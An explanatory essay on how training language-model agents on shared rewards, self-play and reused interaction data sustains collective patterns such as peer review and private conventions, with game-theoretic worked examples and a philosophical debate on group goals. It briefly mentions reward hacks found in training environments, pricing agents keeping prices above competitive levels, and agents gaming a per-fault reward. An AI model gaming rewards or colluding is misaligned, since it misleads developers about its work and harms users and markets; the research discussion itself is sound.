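# How retraining on multi-agent rollouts sustains collective behaviour, and whether it gives the group a goal

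## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as running code, searching the web, editing files and sending messages. Developers increasingly put several agents on one task and then train the underlying model on records of what the agents did together. This training can preserve collective patterns, which are regularities in how agents act together rather than in what any one agent does. For example, two agents may settle into a division of labour or a private signal, and agents that set prices for rival sellers may come to keep those prices above the competitive level.

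The causal question is when a pattern in a group's behaviour affects outcomes in a way that leads training to preserve or spread the pattern. The philosophical question is whether this feedback justifies saying that the group itself, and not only its members, has a goal. Social scientists and philosophers argued over closely related questions about states, classes and firms long before anyone trained a language model.

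### A team in which one agent checks another

Suppose a developer gives two agents a damaged software library to repair. An automatic grader runs 37 tests, and the team's score is the number that pass. The developer runs the team on this task many times. In most attempts both agents write code, hand it in and fail a few tests. In some attempts the second agent happens to read what the first has written, finds the fault behind a failing test and sends a message about it. The first agent repairs the fault and the score goes up. The developer then trains the model to be more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts. After many rounds, the second agent (the checker) reviews the work of the first (the writer) nearly every time, though nobody instructed it to and the grader gives no points for checking.

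The example simplifies a real one. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small organisation. An agent acting as chief executive hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. One team was restoring functions that had been removed from a software library and could not reach full marks. Its test engineer traced a failing test to a teammate's helper function and proposed a fix. The teammate applied it and reported a score of 36 out of 37.

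Reviews like this became more common over the training run. Zarov and colleagues used a language model to label messages as peer review if they evaluated another member's work and gave a verdict. The share of organisations with at least one review rose from 40% to 67%. Longer episodes may explain part of this increase, because the developers raised the time limit from two hours to just over five during training. But the text that agents wrote and read in reviews also rose per hour of activity, from about 900 tokens (word fragments) to 2,900, which longer episodes alone would not produce. Reviews were sometimes wrong, so if reviewing helps such teams, it does so on average rather than every time. In one chemistry task, for example, an analyst "corrected" a colleague who had read a four-membered ring correctly.

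### How joint work gets back into the weights

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent sees into what it does. In a language model, the policy consists of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next token is, given the text so far. A rollout is the record of one attempt from start to finish, and the reward is the number that grades the attempt. A multi-agent rollout records several agents acting and affecting one another, and includes their messages as well as their work. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes the usual cycle of reinforcement learning, in which the current model acts in an environment and collects rewards, and an optimisation step then changes its weights.

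The weight update changes the weights so that the actions in better-than-average rollouts become more probable and the actions in worse ones less probable. A rollout's advantage is how far its score lies above or below that of comparable rollouts. A writer that receives the message "your helper function is wrong" can respond to it at once, because the message is now part of its context, the text it takes as input. The context is lost when the episode ends, and only what the update has put into the weights carries over to the next episode.

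A frozen agent's weights no longer change, but it still responds to its context, so it can take part in a pattern without learning it. Zarov and colleagues mention that the developers of Kimi K2.5, another language model, trained only the agent that assigns work and froze the agents that receive it. They did this because training was unstable and it was hard to tell which agent deserved credit for a result. If the checker were frozen, the writer could still learn to ask for checks and act on them, but the checker would not become more willing to check or better at it.

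In *Avalon-M1* all the agents run on the same weights, an arrangement called parameter sharing, and none is frozen. Specialists differ only in their context, which contains the description of their role and whatever they have read and done since. Zarov and colleagues liken the weights to a gene pool, in which training reinforces the roles that succeed. The writer and the checker are therefore the same policy in different contexts, and a single update can make that policy more likely to report a fault as the checker and more likely to repair one as the writer. Parameter sharing also makes it harder to say what the members of the group are, since there is one set of weights but several contexts.

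Interaction between agents returns to the weights by three main routes.

- **Shared reward:** every agent in the rollout receives the same score for the joint outcome, as in *Avalon-M1* and in the work of Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, who trained teams of identical agents with no leader and no assigned roles.
- **Self-play:** the policy trains with or against copies or earlier versions of itself, as the language models of Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, did in strategic games.
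- **Reused interaction data:** developers keep the records of some episodes and train the model to imitate them, which Jha and colleagues did for comparison with episodes in which a communicating team had succeeded.

### Elster's objection to explaining things by their benefits

The natural explanation for why the checker checks is that checking helps the team. Social scientists have explained institutions in the same way since their disciplines began. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, a chapter by the philosopher Harold Kincaid, gives two classic cases: Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity, and Marx's view that the state serves the interests of the ruling class. Neither man needed to suppose that anyone had planned this. A functional explanation explains why something persists by citing its effects, and Kincaid thinks that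 some such explanations are sound.

The social theorist Jon Elster thought that most of them were not. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he attacked the assumption, which he found throughout Marxist writing, that every institution of capitalist society serves capitalism and survives because it does. He made the objection more exact in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982). A blog post on that article, *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), quotes his starting definition, which says that an institution often has effects that benefit some dominant structure, that the actors did not intend, and that the beneficiaries do not trace to the institution. Hardly anyone would deny that institutions have such effects. Elster objected to the further, contested inference that institutions exist because of these effects, on the ground that the social sciences have no counterpart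 to natural selection.

He returned to the matter in an essay for John Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986), where he wrote that a benefit may be an accident, or that the benefit and the institution may both result from a third factor. His example of the latter comes from the historian Paul Veyne. The subjects of ancient rulers resigned themselves to their condition, and their resignation was useful to the rulers. Severe inequality both led the subjects to adjust their wishes to what they could have and made their resignation useful. Even if it were a true law that resignation occurs whenever it would be useful to the rulers, it would still be wrong to explain the resignation by its usefulness.

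An event's effects come after it, so they cannot explain why it happened. They can help explain a recurring pattern, though, if the effects of earlier instances bring about later ones. In a case Elster sketches, talented people rise out of the exploited class, which makes the regime more prosperous. Prosperity creates openings and gives the regime legitimacy, so people try to better themselves instead of rebelling. More of them then rise, which makes the regime more prosperous again.

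The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished functional explanations from claims about effects in his comments on student papers, Williams and others (2004), *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*. One student had mentioned the finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school. Wright replied that this is a claim about what breakfast does. A functional explanation would say that children eat breakfast because it has this effect, and would have to show how doing well at school leads back to eating breakfast.

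In his essay in Roemer's collection, Elster conceded to the philosopher G. A. Cohen that a well-established law of the form "whenever the practice would help, it occurs" could in principle support a functional explanation before anyone knew the mechanism. He called the demand for the complete loop "excessively purist" in principle, but kept it as the only workable policy for research. Some philosophers require even less and accept virtual selection, which requires only that feedback would restore the pattern if it began to fade.

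### The conditions in a training run

Elster's texts of 1982 and 1986 together set five conditions for explaining a pattern by its function.

1. The thing explained is a recurring pattern and not a single event.
2. It has an effect that benefits someone.
3. The actors who produce the effect do not intend it.
4. Those who benefit do not recognise where the benefit comes from.
5. The effect feeds back and maintains the pattern.

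Recurrence is easy to find in a training run because the same policy attempts the same task repeatedly. Zarov and colleagues compared rollouts mostly in groups of sixteen, and Jha and colleagues in groups of eight. A pattern is a tendency of the policy, such as its tendency to check, rather than a single event such as one check in one episode.

The group also benefits, but only in the sense that the team with a checker scores higher on the joint outcome. The developer assigns the score, which does the agents no good apart from its effect on the next update. A higher score need not help the user either. For example, Zarov and colleagues found reward hacks, ways to score without doing the intended work, in the environments they trained on, and had to repair them.

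The conditions about intention and recognition fit loosely. Elster's institutions benefit people who never aimed at that benefit, but a developer who rewards passed tests does aim at that result. The developer need not intend the means by which agents achieve it. The *Avalon-M1* reward gives no credit for reviews, and Zarov and colleagues deliberately kept the messaging tools simple so that training, rather than design, would determine how agents use them. But they also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so they are partly responsible for the supply of colleagues free to review.

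A further difficulty is that a language model may write in its reasoning that a check would help the team. The share of *Avalon-M1* team rollouts in which a specialist's reasoning plans or offers help to a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%. If that reasoning is taken at face value, the agents anticipate the benefit, and Elster would call an explanation by anticipated effects intentional, not functional. But both kinds of explanation can hold, at different levels. The agent's reasoning may explain why it checked on this occasion, while the training updates explain why the policy produces such reasoning at all. Elster's condition on intention separates the two kinds of explanation, and a training run needs some substitute for it. A reasonable one is that the pattern should depend on its actual effect, whatever the agents expect. Suppose that checks stopped improving the score while the agents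 went on writing that checks help. If further training then made checking rarer, the actual effect had been sustaining it.

Feedback is the condition that training fits best, and the one Elster thought social science could seldom meet. The training code specifies how a higher score makes an action more probable. Wright's comments on Williams and the other students point out that Elster accepted one social case of this kind, competition between firms, where firms with profitable practices survive even if no manager chose those practices for profit. A training run resembles that case, except that no agent dies out and the developer repeatedly revises one policy. Elster also worried that societies change too fast for institutions to adapt to them. Much of that worry does not apply to training, because a developer can hold the grader fixed for hundreds of updates, although each agent's teammates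 change as it does.

Even if a run contains a feedback mechanism, that mechanism may not maintain every pattern found in the run. Jha and colleagues describe their method as reinforcing whatever separates successful teams from failed ones, which may include habits that did not help the teams succeed. Suppose that the writer sometimes finishes early by luck, that teams that finish early score well, and that the idle second agent fills the spare time with checks that find nothing. The update will still make checking more likely. Spare time plays the same role here as inequality does in Veyne's case. Checking may also come from outside the loop, such as from a prompt that requires it or from examples that the model imitated at an earlier stage. *Avalon-M1* started from a model fine-tuned on another model's traces, and reviews already appeared in 40% of its organisations early on, so feedback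 from the reward could explain at most the rise from that level and the habit's persistence.

### Benefit, function and goal

Three claims about the checking team are easy to confuse. One is the benefit claim, that checking raises the team's score. A developer can test it by forbidding checks and comparing the scores.

The function claim is that checking persists because it raises the score. This is a claim about history, and it is separate from the claim that checking raises the score now. Either can be true without the other. If a prompt orders the checks, they may raise the score, but that isn't why they persist. A developer may also finish training and give the team new tasks where checks only waste time. The weights will still produce the checks, but checking will no longer have its selected effect, which is the philosophical term for the effect that led training to retain it over the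 alternatives.

The goal claim is that the team as a group aims to pass the tests. This claim is stronger than the function claim, or at least different from it. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but few people would say it is trying to. The developer wants the two agents' code to pass the tests, but that goal may be the developer's alone. One sign that the group had its own goal would be that it found other means when somebody blocked the usual ones. For example, the writer might begin to test its own code once the checker was gone.

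Descriptions of these systems usually overlook such differences. Zarov and colleagues define agent organisations as co-operative groups that "pursue a shared company objective", so their definition uses the language of goals from the start. The growth of peer review is a trend over training, and that trend alone does not show that the reviews raised scores, let alone that the group has a goal.

There are three views on what would justify saying that the group has a goal. The first is that selection is enough. If training retained checking because it made the team succeed, then success is what the team is for and counts as its goal. The second is that training only ever selects policies, so a "group goal" is shorthand for what the policy does in several contexts at once. This is close to Elster's insistence that social phenomena be explained in terms of individuals. The third is that, whatever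 the group's history, we can attribute a goal to it whenever doing so predicts its behaviour, including after circumstances change.

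## How an update on a shared reward changes a collective pattern

The claim that training retained checking because it helped the team is a claim about weight updates. In the simplest case, an update follows a short formula, which we can use to work out what happens to a team member that did nothing useful, and what happens to checking once every team does it.

### One multiplier for every agent's actions

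The agents share weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in context $c$. In a language model, an action is one token. Agent $k$ takes its $t$-th action $a_{k,t}$ in context $c_{k,t}$. The probability $P_\theta(\tau)$ of a rollout $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of all these actions and of everything the agents do not control, such as the output of a test.

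The developer wants to raise $J(\theta)$, the average of the joint score $R(\tau)$ over rollouts. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Since the gradient of $P_\theta$ equals $P_\theta$ times the gradient of $\log P_\theta$, the gradient of $J$ is the average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the test outputs drop out because they do not depend on the weights. This leaves

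$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{k,t}\mid c_{k,t})\Big].$$

Each term in the double sum is the direction in parameter space that makes one action by one agent more probable in its context. The same advantage multiplies every term. The baseline $b$ is a score that the reward is compared with. Subtracting a constant baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all rollouts always add up to one, but a good choice of $b$ makes the estimate much less noisy.

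Many developers use the mean score of a group of rollouts on the same task as the baseline. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO, the best-known method of this kind, from the general theory. The version in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) only subtracts the group mean from the score, so it is the easiest to work through by hand. Practical methods also limit how far one update can move the policy, but the derivation leaves this limit out.

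For *Avalon-M1*, Zarov and colleagues add up the rewards that all agents earn in a rollout and apply the resulting advantage to every token the agents wrote. The update counts each message once, as an action of its sender. The message is only context for its receiver, so the update does not train the receiver to produce it.

### Helpers and idlers

Suppose the developer runs the library repair eight times. In two rollouts the checker reports a fault and the writer repairs it, and these teams each score 0.8. The other six teams lack this exchange and each score 0.4. The mean is 0.5, so the advantage is +0.3 for the first two rollouts and −0.1 for the other six. Every token in the two higher-scoring rollouts gets the multiplier +0.3, including tokens that contributed nothing to the score.

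Suppose a third agent idles in one of the two rollouts with checking and in three of the six without. When it idles in a successful rollout, the update promotes its idling with the same multiplier as the checker's report. But over all eight rollouts, the multipliers on idling add up to 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, while those on checking add up to +0.6. A single score can distinguish helpers from idlers only across rollouts, because helping goes with high scores and idling does not.

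With only eight rollouts, an update can reinforce an action that merely coincided with high reward. If the third agent had idled in both rollouts with checking and in two of the others, the multipliers on idling would have added up to +0.4, and the update would have reinforced idling. Such coincidences average out over many groups, but larger teams need more groups, because in a team of nine each agent's multiplier also depends on what eight others did.

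A correlation within one group is therefore enough to make an action more probable after one update, but not to make it steadily more probable over many updates. For example, when the lucky writer finishes early, its teammate has time for checks that find nothing, and a single update may promote those checks. But the teammate only sometimes uses the spare time to check, and the team scores equally well either way. The updates promote both choices in proportion to how often each occurs, so the two effects cancel on average, although useless checks can still become more probable by chance.

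Useless or harmful habits can still spread if the weights tie them to useful ones. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built such a case in a single small language model. They first taught it, by imitation, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" correctly answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Barzdukas and colleagues tied the habits together on purpose and do not expect natural failures to look much like this. Still, a team's checking habit could spread together with,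 for example, a habit of deferring to whoever spoke last.

### The share of teams that check

Evolutionary game theory describes how types spread in a population when those that do better than average multiply faster. Its standard formula, the replicator equation, is

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(r_i - \bar{r}),$$

where $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, $r_i$ its average payoff and $\bar{r}$ the average payoff of the whole population. If rollouts with and without checking count as two types, the payoff difference $r_i - \bar{r}$ is the advantage. One multiplicative step of size 1 multiplies each type's share by the exponential of its advantage and rescales the shares so that they add up to one. In the example it moves the share of rollouts with checking from 0.25 to about 0.33.

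Training resembles replicator selection closely but not exactly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies graders that make mistakes, shows that GRPO reduces to replicator-type selection when the grader makes no mistakes. Barzdukas and colleagues analysed ordinary gradient ascent on a mixture of fixed policies, where training changes only how often the model follows each policy. Their equation has an extra factor, the policy's current share, so rare policies gain more slowly. In the example, an ordinary gradient step of size 1 moves the share from 0.25 to only 0.28.

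Step sizes are arbitrary, so it is more useful to compare how each rule changes common and rare patterns. For a benefit of 0.4, a replicator step of size 1 raises the log-odds of checking (the logarithm of its share divided by the remaining share) by 0.4, however rare checking is. An ordinary gradient step raises them by 0.15 if a quarter of teams check, but by only 0.008 if one team in a hundred does. A new way of working together may therefore take much longer to become common than the evolutionary comparison suggests. The natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in probabilities, removes this dependence on how common the pattern is and recovers the replicator equation. The optimisers that developers use on language models rescale gradients in other ways and follow neither rule exactly.

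The extra factor also limits what functional explanations can account for. Under the replicator equation, two equally good types keep the same ratio to each other. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary gradient ascent, the more common of two equally good policies pulls further ahead as long as some worse policy remains in the mixture. If some checkers report faults by message and others write them in a shared file, and both methods work equally well, training will favour whichever was more common at the start. The benefit of reporting faults then explains why training favoured reporting over silence, but not why it favoured one method of reporting over the other.

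### A pattern in two halves

The replicator calculation treats checking as a single trait that a rollout has or lacks. The update formula, however, has terms for the checker's tokens and the writer's tokens but none for the exchange between the agents. The exchange becomes more common only if the checker reports more often or the writer acts on more reports.

Suppose the checker reports a fault half the time and the writer acts on half of the reports, so a quarter of rollouts contain the complete exchange. The team's expected score is 0.6 when the checker reports a fault, since half of those reports lead to a repair, and 0.4 when it stays silent. Reporting therefore raises the expected score by 0.2, half as much as the complete exchange does. If a multiplicative step of size 1 changes each agent's choice separately, both rates rise from 0.50 to 0.55, and the share of rollouts with the complete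 exchange rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The replicator calculation gives a higher share, 0.33, because here some reports go unanswered and don't raise the score.

The checker's reporting and the writer's acting on reports are each worth more when the other is common. If the writer acted on one report in ten, a report would be worth only 0.04, and the checker would have little to learn from. Patterns between agents are therefore hard to start. Once both behaviours are fairly common, each strengthens the training signal for the other, and both increase faster until few lapses remain. The starting model can make a large difference, since it may have learned both behaviours by imitating another model's work before reinforcement learning begins.

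### When every team already checks

Suppose that after many updates all eight rollouts contain checking and score 0.8. The mean is also 0.8, so every advantage is zero and the update reinforces nothing, including the checking that earlier updates made common. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) proves that in GRPO generally, equal rewards within a group give no gradient from the reward. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) puts groups in which every rollout succeeds and groups in which every rollout fails in the same "dead zone".

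If one of the eight teams lapses and scores 0.4, the mean falls to 0.75. That team's rollout gets −0.35 and each of the other seven gets +0.05.

| Rollouts with checking | Mean score | Advantage with checking | Advantage without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.40 | none to compare | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.50 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.80 | 0 | none to compare |

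The philosopher Philip Pettit calls feedback that acts only on lapses "virtual selection". In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000), he argues that social scientists can explain why a pattern is robust without explaining why it emerged or what has sustained it. He uses this point to defend functional explanation against the charge that it fails to supply a mechanism.

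While all rollouts earn the same reward, checking persists because nothing is changing the weights. Its benefit explains only why training would restore it after a lapse. Similarly, a thermostat set to 18 degrees explains why a room will stay warm on a cold night, but not why it is warm on a sunny afternoon when the heating has been off all day. Over that stretch of training, the loop explains the resilience of checking but not its persistence, so Elster, who wanted an actual feedback loop, would have a point. The benefit did have an effect earlier, when updates that responded to it gave the weights their present values.

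In practice, long stretches without a lapse should be uncommon. Language models sample tokens at random, so even a policy that checks in 99% of rollouts will lapse at least once in about 8% of groups of eight. For groups of sixteen, the size Zarov and colleagues mostly used, the figure is about 15%.

Other influences can also wear a habit down. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and *ExTra* points out that in a tied group only this penalty remains. If the reference model checked less often, the penalty lowers the rate of checking until lapses are common enough for the reward to counteract it. Updates from unrelated tasks may have a similar effect. *Avalon-M1*, for example, trained one set of weights on 147 environments. If something keeps wearing the habit down and the reward keeps restoring it,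 the benefit of checking explains why checking persists, since the habit would otherwise fade. If nothing wears it down, only Pettit's weaker kind of explanation is available.

The correction can be slow or absent. If the writer's code happens to be right, a lapse doesn't lower the reward, so no correction follows. Correction also depends on how Zarov and colleagues choose tasks. Among tasks the model has already tried, they mostly repeat those with large advantages. A tied group counts as having zero advantage, so tasks on which every team does equally well come up less often, although a small part of the sampling favours tasks that haven't been tried for a long time. On a mastered task, a habit could therefore weaken for some time before a lapse brought a correction. Once the developer stops training, nothing in the weights would restore a lapsed habit, so even virtual selection has ended.

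### What a loop needs

A selection loop can act on a collective pattern only if rollouts differ from one another, the pattern causes a difference in reward, and the weights carry the pattern into later rollouts.

The update compares each attempt only with others at the same task, so a behaviour has to vary among those attempts. If teams check on every hard task and never on an easy one, their behaviour varies a great deal overall, but no group contains both rollouts with checking and rollouts without it for the update to compare. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) makes this precise for pass-or-fail rewards. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the size of the GRPO gradient is at most proportional to the spread of rewards within the group, and this limit is highest when half the attempts succeed.

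Variation is most often lacking at the start, when no team has yet succeeded and no useful pattern can stand out. *Train Less, Learn More* compared checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from several stages of training and found that those with a larger share of problems on which every attempt failed performed worse (correlation −0.86). This fits the idea that such problems waste training, although weaker models would also fail more often for other reasons. Some developers reward variety directly. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) uses a majority vote among the model's answers as the selection signal and adds a reward for novel reasoning so that the attempts do not all become alike.

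A useful pattern makes no difference to the reward if the grader does not measure its benefit. For example, two agents working in parallel may finish in half the time, but a score that ignores time does not favour them over one agent working alone. Zarov and colleagues therefore impose a time limit and count the reward earned before it runs out. Even then, teams that earn the same reward within the limit get the same score, however early one of them finishes. The update therefore reinforces parallel work only where the limit would otherwise have cut the work short.

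The difference in score need not be large. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* describes the common form of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the first group of eight, this turns +0.3 and −0.1 into about +1.73 and −0.58. If checking raised the score by 0.004 instead of 0.4 and nothing else affected it, these values would be the same. In real groups, many other things affect the score, and their effects outweigh such a small benefit.

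A collective pattern can spread because of a difference in reward that something else caused. Alice's refusals, for example, spread because the same character gave correct answers elsewhere. If a useless collective habit spread this way, training would have produced it, partly through the reward, but the habit's own effects would not have helped to retain it.

A common and useful pattern can still fail to carry over to later episodes, because agents can sustain it through their context alone. For example, each team might agree early on to mark finished files with an arbitrarily chosen word. The word coordinates the team during the episode because it is in every agent's context, but the next team may choose a different one. Updates could strengthen the habit of agreeing on a marker without making any particular marker more common, so each team's convention would end with its episode. Updates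 for other tasks may also overwrite a pattern that has reached the weights.

### Credit for single agents, and frozen teammates

An idle agent gets the same multiplier as the useful ones, which looks like a flaw. Researchers have long tried to estimate what each agent contributed, a problem they call credit assignment. In its general theory, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* defines the advantage of an action as the expected return after taking it minus the average expected return from the same situation. In a team, an agent's action would be compared with how the team would probably have done if that agent had acted as it usually does and the others had behaved as they did. With a perfect estimate, idling that makes no difference would get a multiplier of zero in every rollout, rather than only on average.

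This kind of credit removes noise without changing the average direction of the update, because the comparison score does not depend on the action the agent took. Checking would spread faster, but still because it benefits the team. If the developer instead rewarded the checker for its own work, with a point for each fault it reported, the checker could learn to report trivial faults that waste the team's time. The benefit to the team would then no longer explain the habit.

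Zarov and colleagues did not estimate individual contributions, and their teams still improved over training. They also cite earlier work on cooperative agents in which training on the team reward alone matched methods built for credit assignment. It seems that teams can learn despite the noise from a shared score, though the noise may well make training take more compute.

The developers of Kimi K2.5 avoided the problem by freezing every agent except the one that assigns the work, which they call the orchestrator. According to their technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents work in parallel and run on fixed checkpoints from partway through training. The developers reasoned that whether the final answer is correct does not show how well each subagent worked. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found that among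 the industrial systems it covered, only Kimi K2.5's developers had publicly described training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The survey lists the system's reported scale as up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

Freezing the subagents removes their terms from the sum in the formula. Only the terms for the orchestrator's own tokens remain, and the subagents' replies are part of its context, like the output of a test. If the repair team's checker were frozen and reported faults half the time, the complete exchange could occur in at most half of the rollouts, however responsive the writer became. The writer could exceed that limit only by learning to word its requests so that the checker reported faults more often. An orchestrator has the same indirect influence on its subagents, since it decides what each one reads.

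Even with the subagents frozen, the Kimi developers found that an orchestrator tends to settle into doing everything itself, which they call serial collapse. An orchestrator that never varies its behaviour by delegating cannot learn whether delegating helps, so they added a reward for creating subagents. Because an orchestrator could collect that reward by creating subagents without giving them sensible tasks, they added another for subtasks the subagents completed. They reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training.

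While the extra rewards last, delegation persists partly because it is rewarded directly. Once they are gone, training sustains delegation only if it helps the team score well on the task within a step limit that counts only the longest of the parallel branches. *Kimi K2.5* reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training. That rise could reflect the temporary rewards, the benefit of delegation, or both, so it doesn't by itself show that the team's success had replaced the extra rewards in reinforcing delegation.

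Frozen subagents are saved versions of a policy, so they keep whatever habits of working with other agents the policy had learned before it was saved.

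## How self-play and reused interaction data keep a pattern going

In the repair team, the habit of checking spread because teams that checked scored higher. Training feedback can also sustain a pattern that is no better than the alternative, or is worse. Both can happen even in very small games.

### Two codes that work equally well

Suppose the checker can only tag each file X or Y. In the first code X means "faulty" and Y means "sound", and the second code swaps the meanings. The team scores 1 when the writer reads the tag as the checker meant it, and 0 otherwise. The model trains by self-play, so the same weights play both parts, and at the start each part uses the first code 55% of the time.

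The policy then succeeds as checker in 55% of attempts with the first code and 45% with the second, because success depends on which code the writer applies. Its success rates as writer are the same. One multiplicative step of size 1 raises the rate at which the policy uses the first code from 55% to about 57%. That widens the gap in success, so the next step is larger, and after seven steps the rate is about 95%. If the rate had started at 45%, the same steps would have lowered it to about 5%.

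A code becomes more useful the more the partner uses it, which was not true of the equally good policies that Barzdukas and colleagues studied. Even the replicator equation therefore enlarges one code's small lead over another.

The score keeps the code in place. If the policy starts to slip into the second code, the agents misread each other and the updates push it back. Being understood therefore helps explain why the agents have a shared code at all, and it is the selected effect of having one. It doesn't explain why they have the first code rather than the second, which would have worked just as well. The explanation for that is the starting rate of 55%, which may itself have been an accident.

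### A loop that holds the worse outcome

*ConventionPlay* (2026), which trains agents to work with unfamiliar partners, counts two policies as compatible if they earn a high joint return. It adds that some conventions yield much higher returns than others, and a training loop can settle on a poor one.

The standard illustration is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. A hunter who chooses hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever the partner does, while one who chooses stag gets 4 if the partner also chooses stag and 0 otherwise. If the partner chooses stag with probability $p$, choosing stag yields $4p$ on average, so it is the better choice only if $p$ is above 3/4.

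Suppose a policy plays both hunters, earns each hunter's own payoff and starts by choosing stag 60% of the time. Stag then earns 2.4 on average and hare earns 3, so the update makes stag rarer. That lowers stag's average payoff further, and the policy moves towards always hunting hare. Each hunter ends up with 3 when 4 was available. A policy that started at 80% would have moved towards always hunting stag. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes outcomes like the first as the main problem with self-play in purely cooperative games: it may reach an inefficient equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour, even though the agents could do better by changing together.

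A shared reward shrinks the trap but does not remove it. If both hunters receive the sum of the payoffs, the team gets 8 when both choose stag, 6 when both choose hare and 3 when they differ. Choosing stag then earns $3+5p$ on average and choosing hare earns $6-3p$, which lowers the threshold to 3/8. The policy that started at 60% now learns to hunt stag, but one that starts at 10% still learns to hunt hare. Both hunters choose stag in only 1% of its rollouts, while in 18% only one does and the team scores 3.

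Hare-hunting has the feedback that Elster asked for, and under a shared reward that feedback runs through the team's score. But when both hunters hunt hare, the team does better than if one changed alone and worse than if both changed. The second comparison has little weight in training because both hunters rarely change in the same rollout. The loop can therefore sustain hare-hunting even though hare-hunting doesn't serve the group.

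### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues studied arbitrary codes in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Players use a limited number of hints to tell each other the colours and numbers of their cards, and together try to build five stacks in order, for at most 25 points. A hint can also have a meaning beyond the one in the rules if the partner knows the convention.

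Twelve pairs of agents learned to play Hanabi in separate runs, using the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading method for the game. The runs differed in network design or in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance events. Agents scored 23.97 on average with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 in cross-play, where agents from different runs play together. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

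Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which gives each agent its own random relabelling of the colours in every training episode. A convention that relies on a particular colour then fails during training too, so training never amplifies any small lead it has. Hu and colleagues also tried adding a training task in which agents predict whether each card is playable.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
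|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with trained partners hardly differ, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not notice the agents' private conventions. Relabelling also leaves some conventions unchanged. One agent trained with other-play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and that convention works however the colours are shuffled.

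Shared conventions earn points in Hanabi. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a method whose first level produces agents that use no conventions. In three-player games, these agents scored 20.52 with their own partners and 20.41 in cross-play, where they played with agents they had not trained with. Agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 and 17.36. The methods differ in other ways, but as a rough estimate, conventions added about three and a half points with training partners and subtracted about three in cross-play.

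Cross-play between seeds is easy to run, but it might miss failures that appear only when separate teams write their own training code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the details of the code for other-play and trained 176 policies on another cooperative game, Yokai. Among the versions that learned to play competently, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. Policies therefore played about as well with partners trained with different code as with partners from another run of the same code, at least in this game and with this method.

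Self-play does not always produce private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained simulated drivers from five random seeds, and they drove about as well with drivers from other runs as with drivers from their own run. Perhaps roads and traffic rules leave fewer equally good solutions, so separate runs are more likely to arrive at the same one.

### Self-play between language models

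A language model has already learned human languages and many human conventions, so its self-play doesn't start from nothing. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi without training them together. Teams that mixed two models scored between what each model scored with copies of itself. Mixing models caused nothing like the fall from 24 points to 2.5, but even the best models averaged only about 15 to 18 points. These results describe what models can do before self-play training, so they don't show what effect many rounds of it would have.

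The evidence on whether language models form new conventions during a conversation is mixed. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), models referred to the same items repeatedly over six rounds. None of the off-the-shelf models settled on short, stable names, and many wrote longer messages over time. After further training, the models wrote shorter messages and became more accurate. The training strengthened a general tendency to form conventions rather than any particular convention. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) is more favourable to the models, but the rest of its title, "just not with each other", indicates that the finding does not extend to conversations between models and people.

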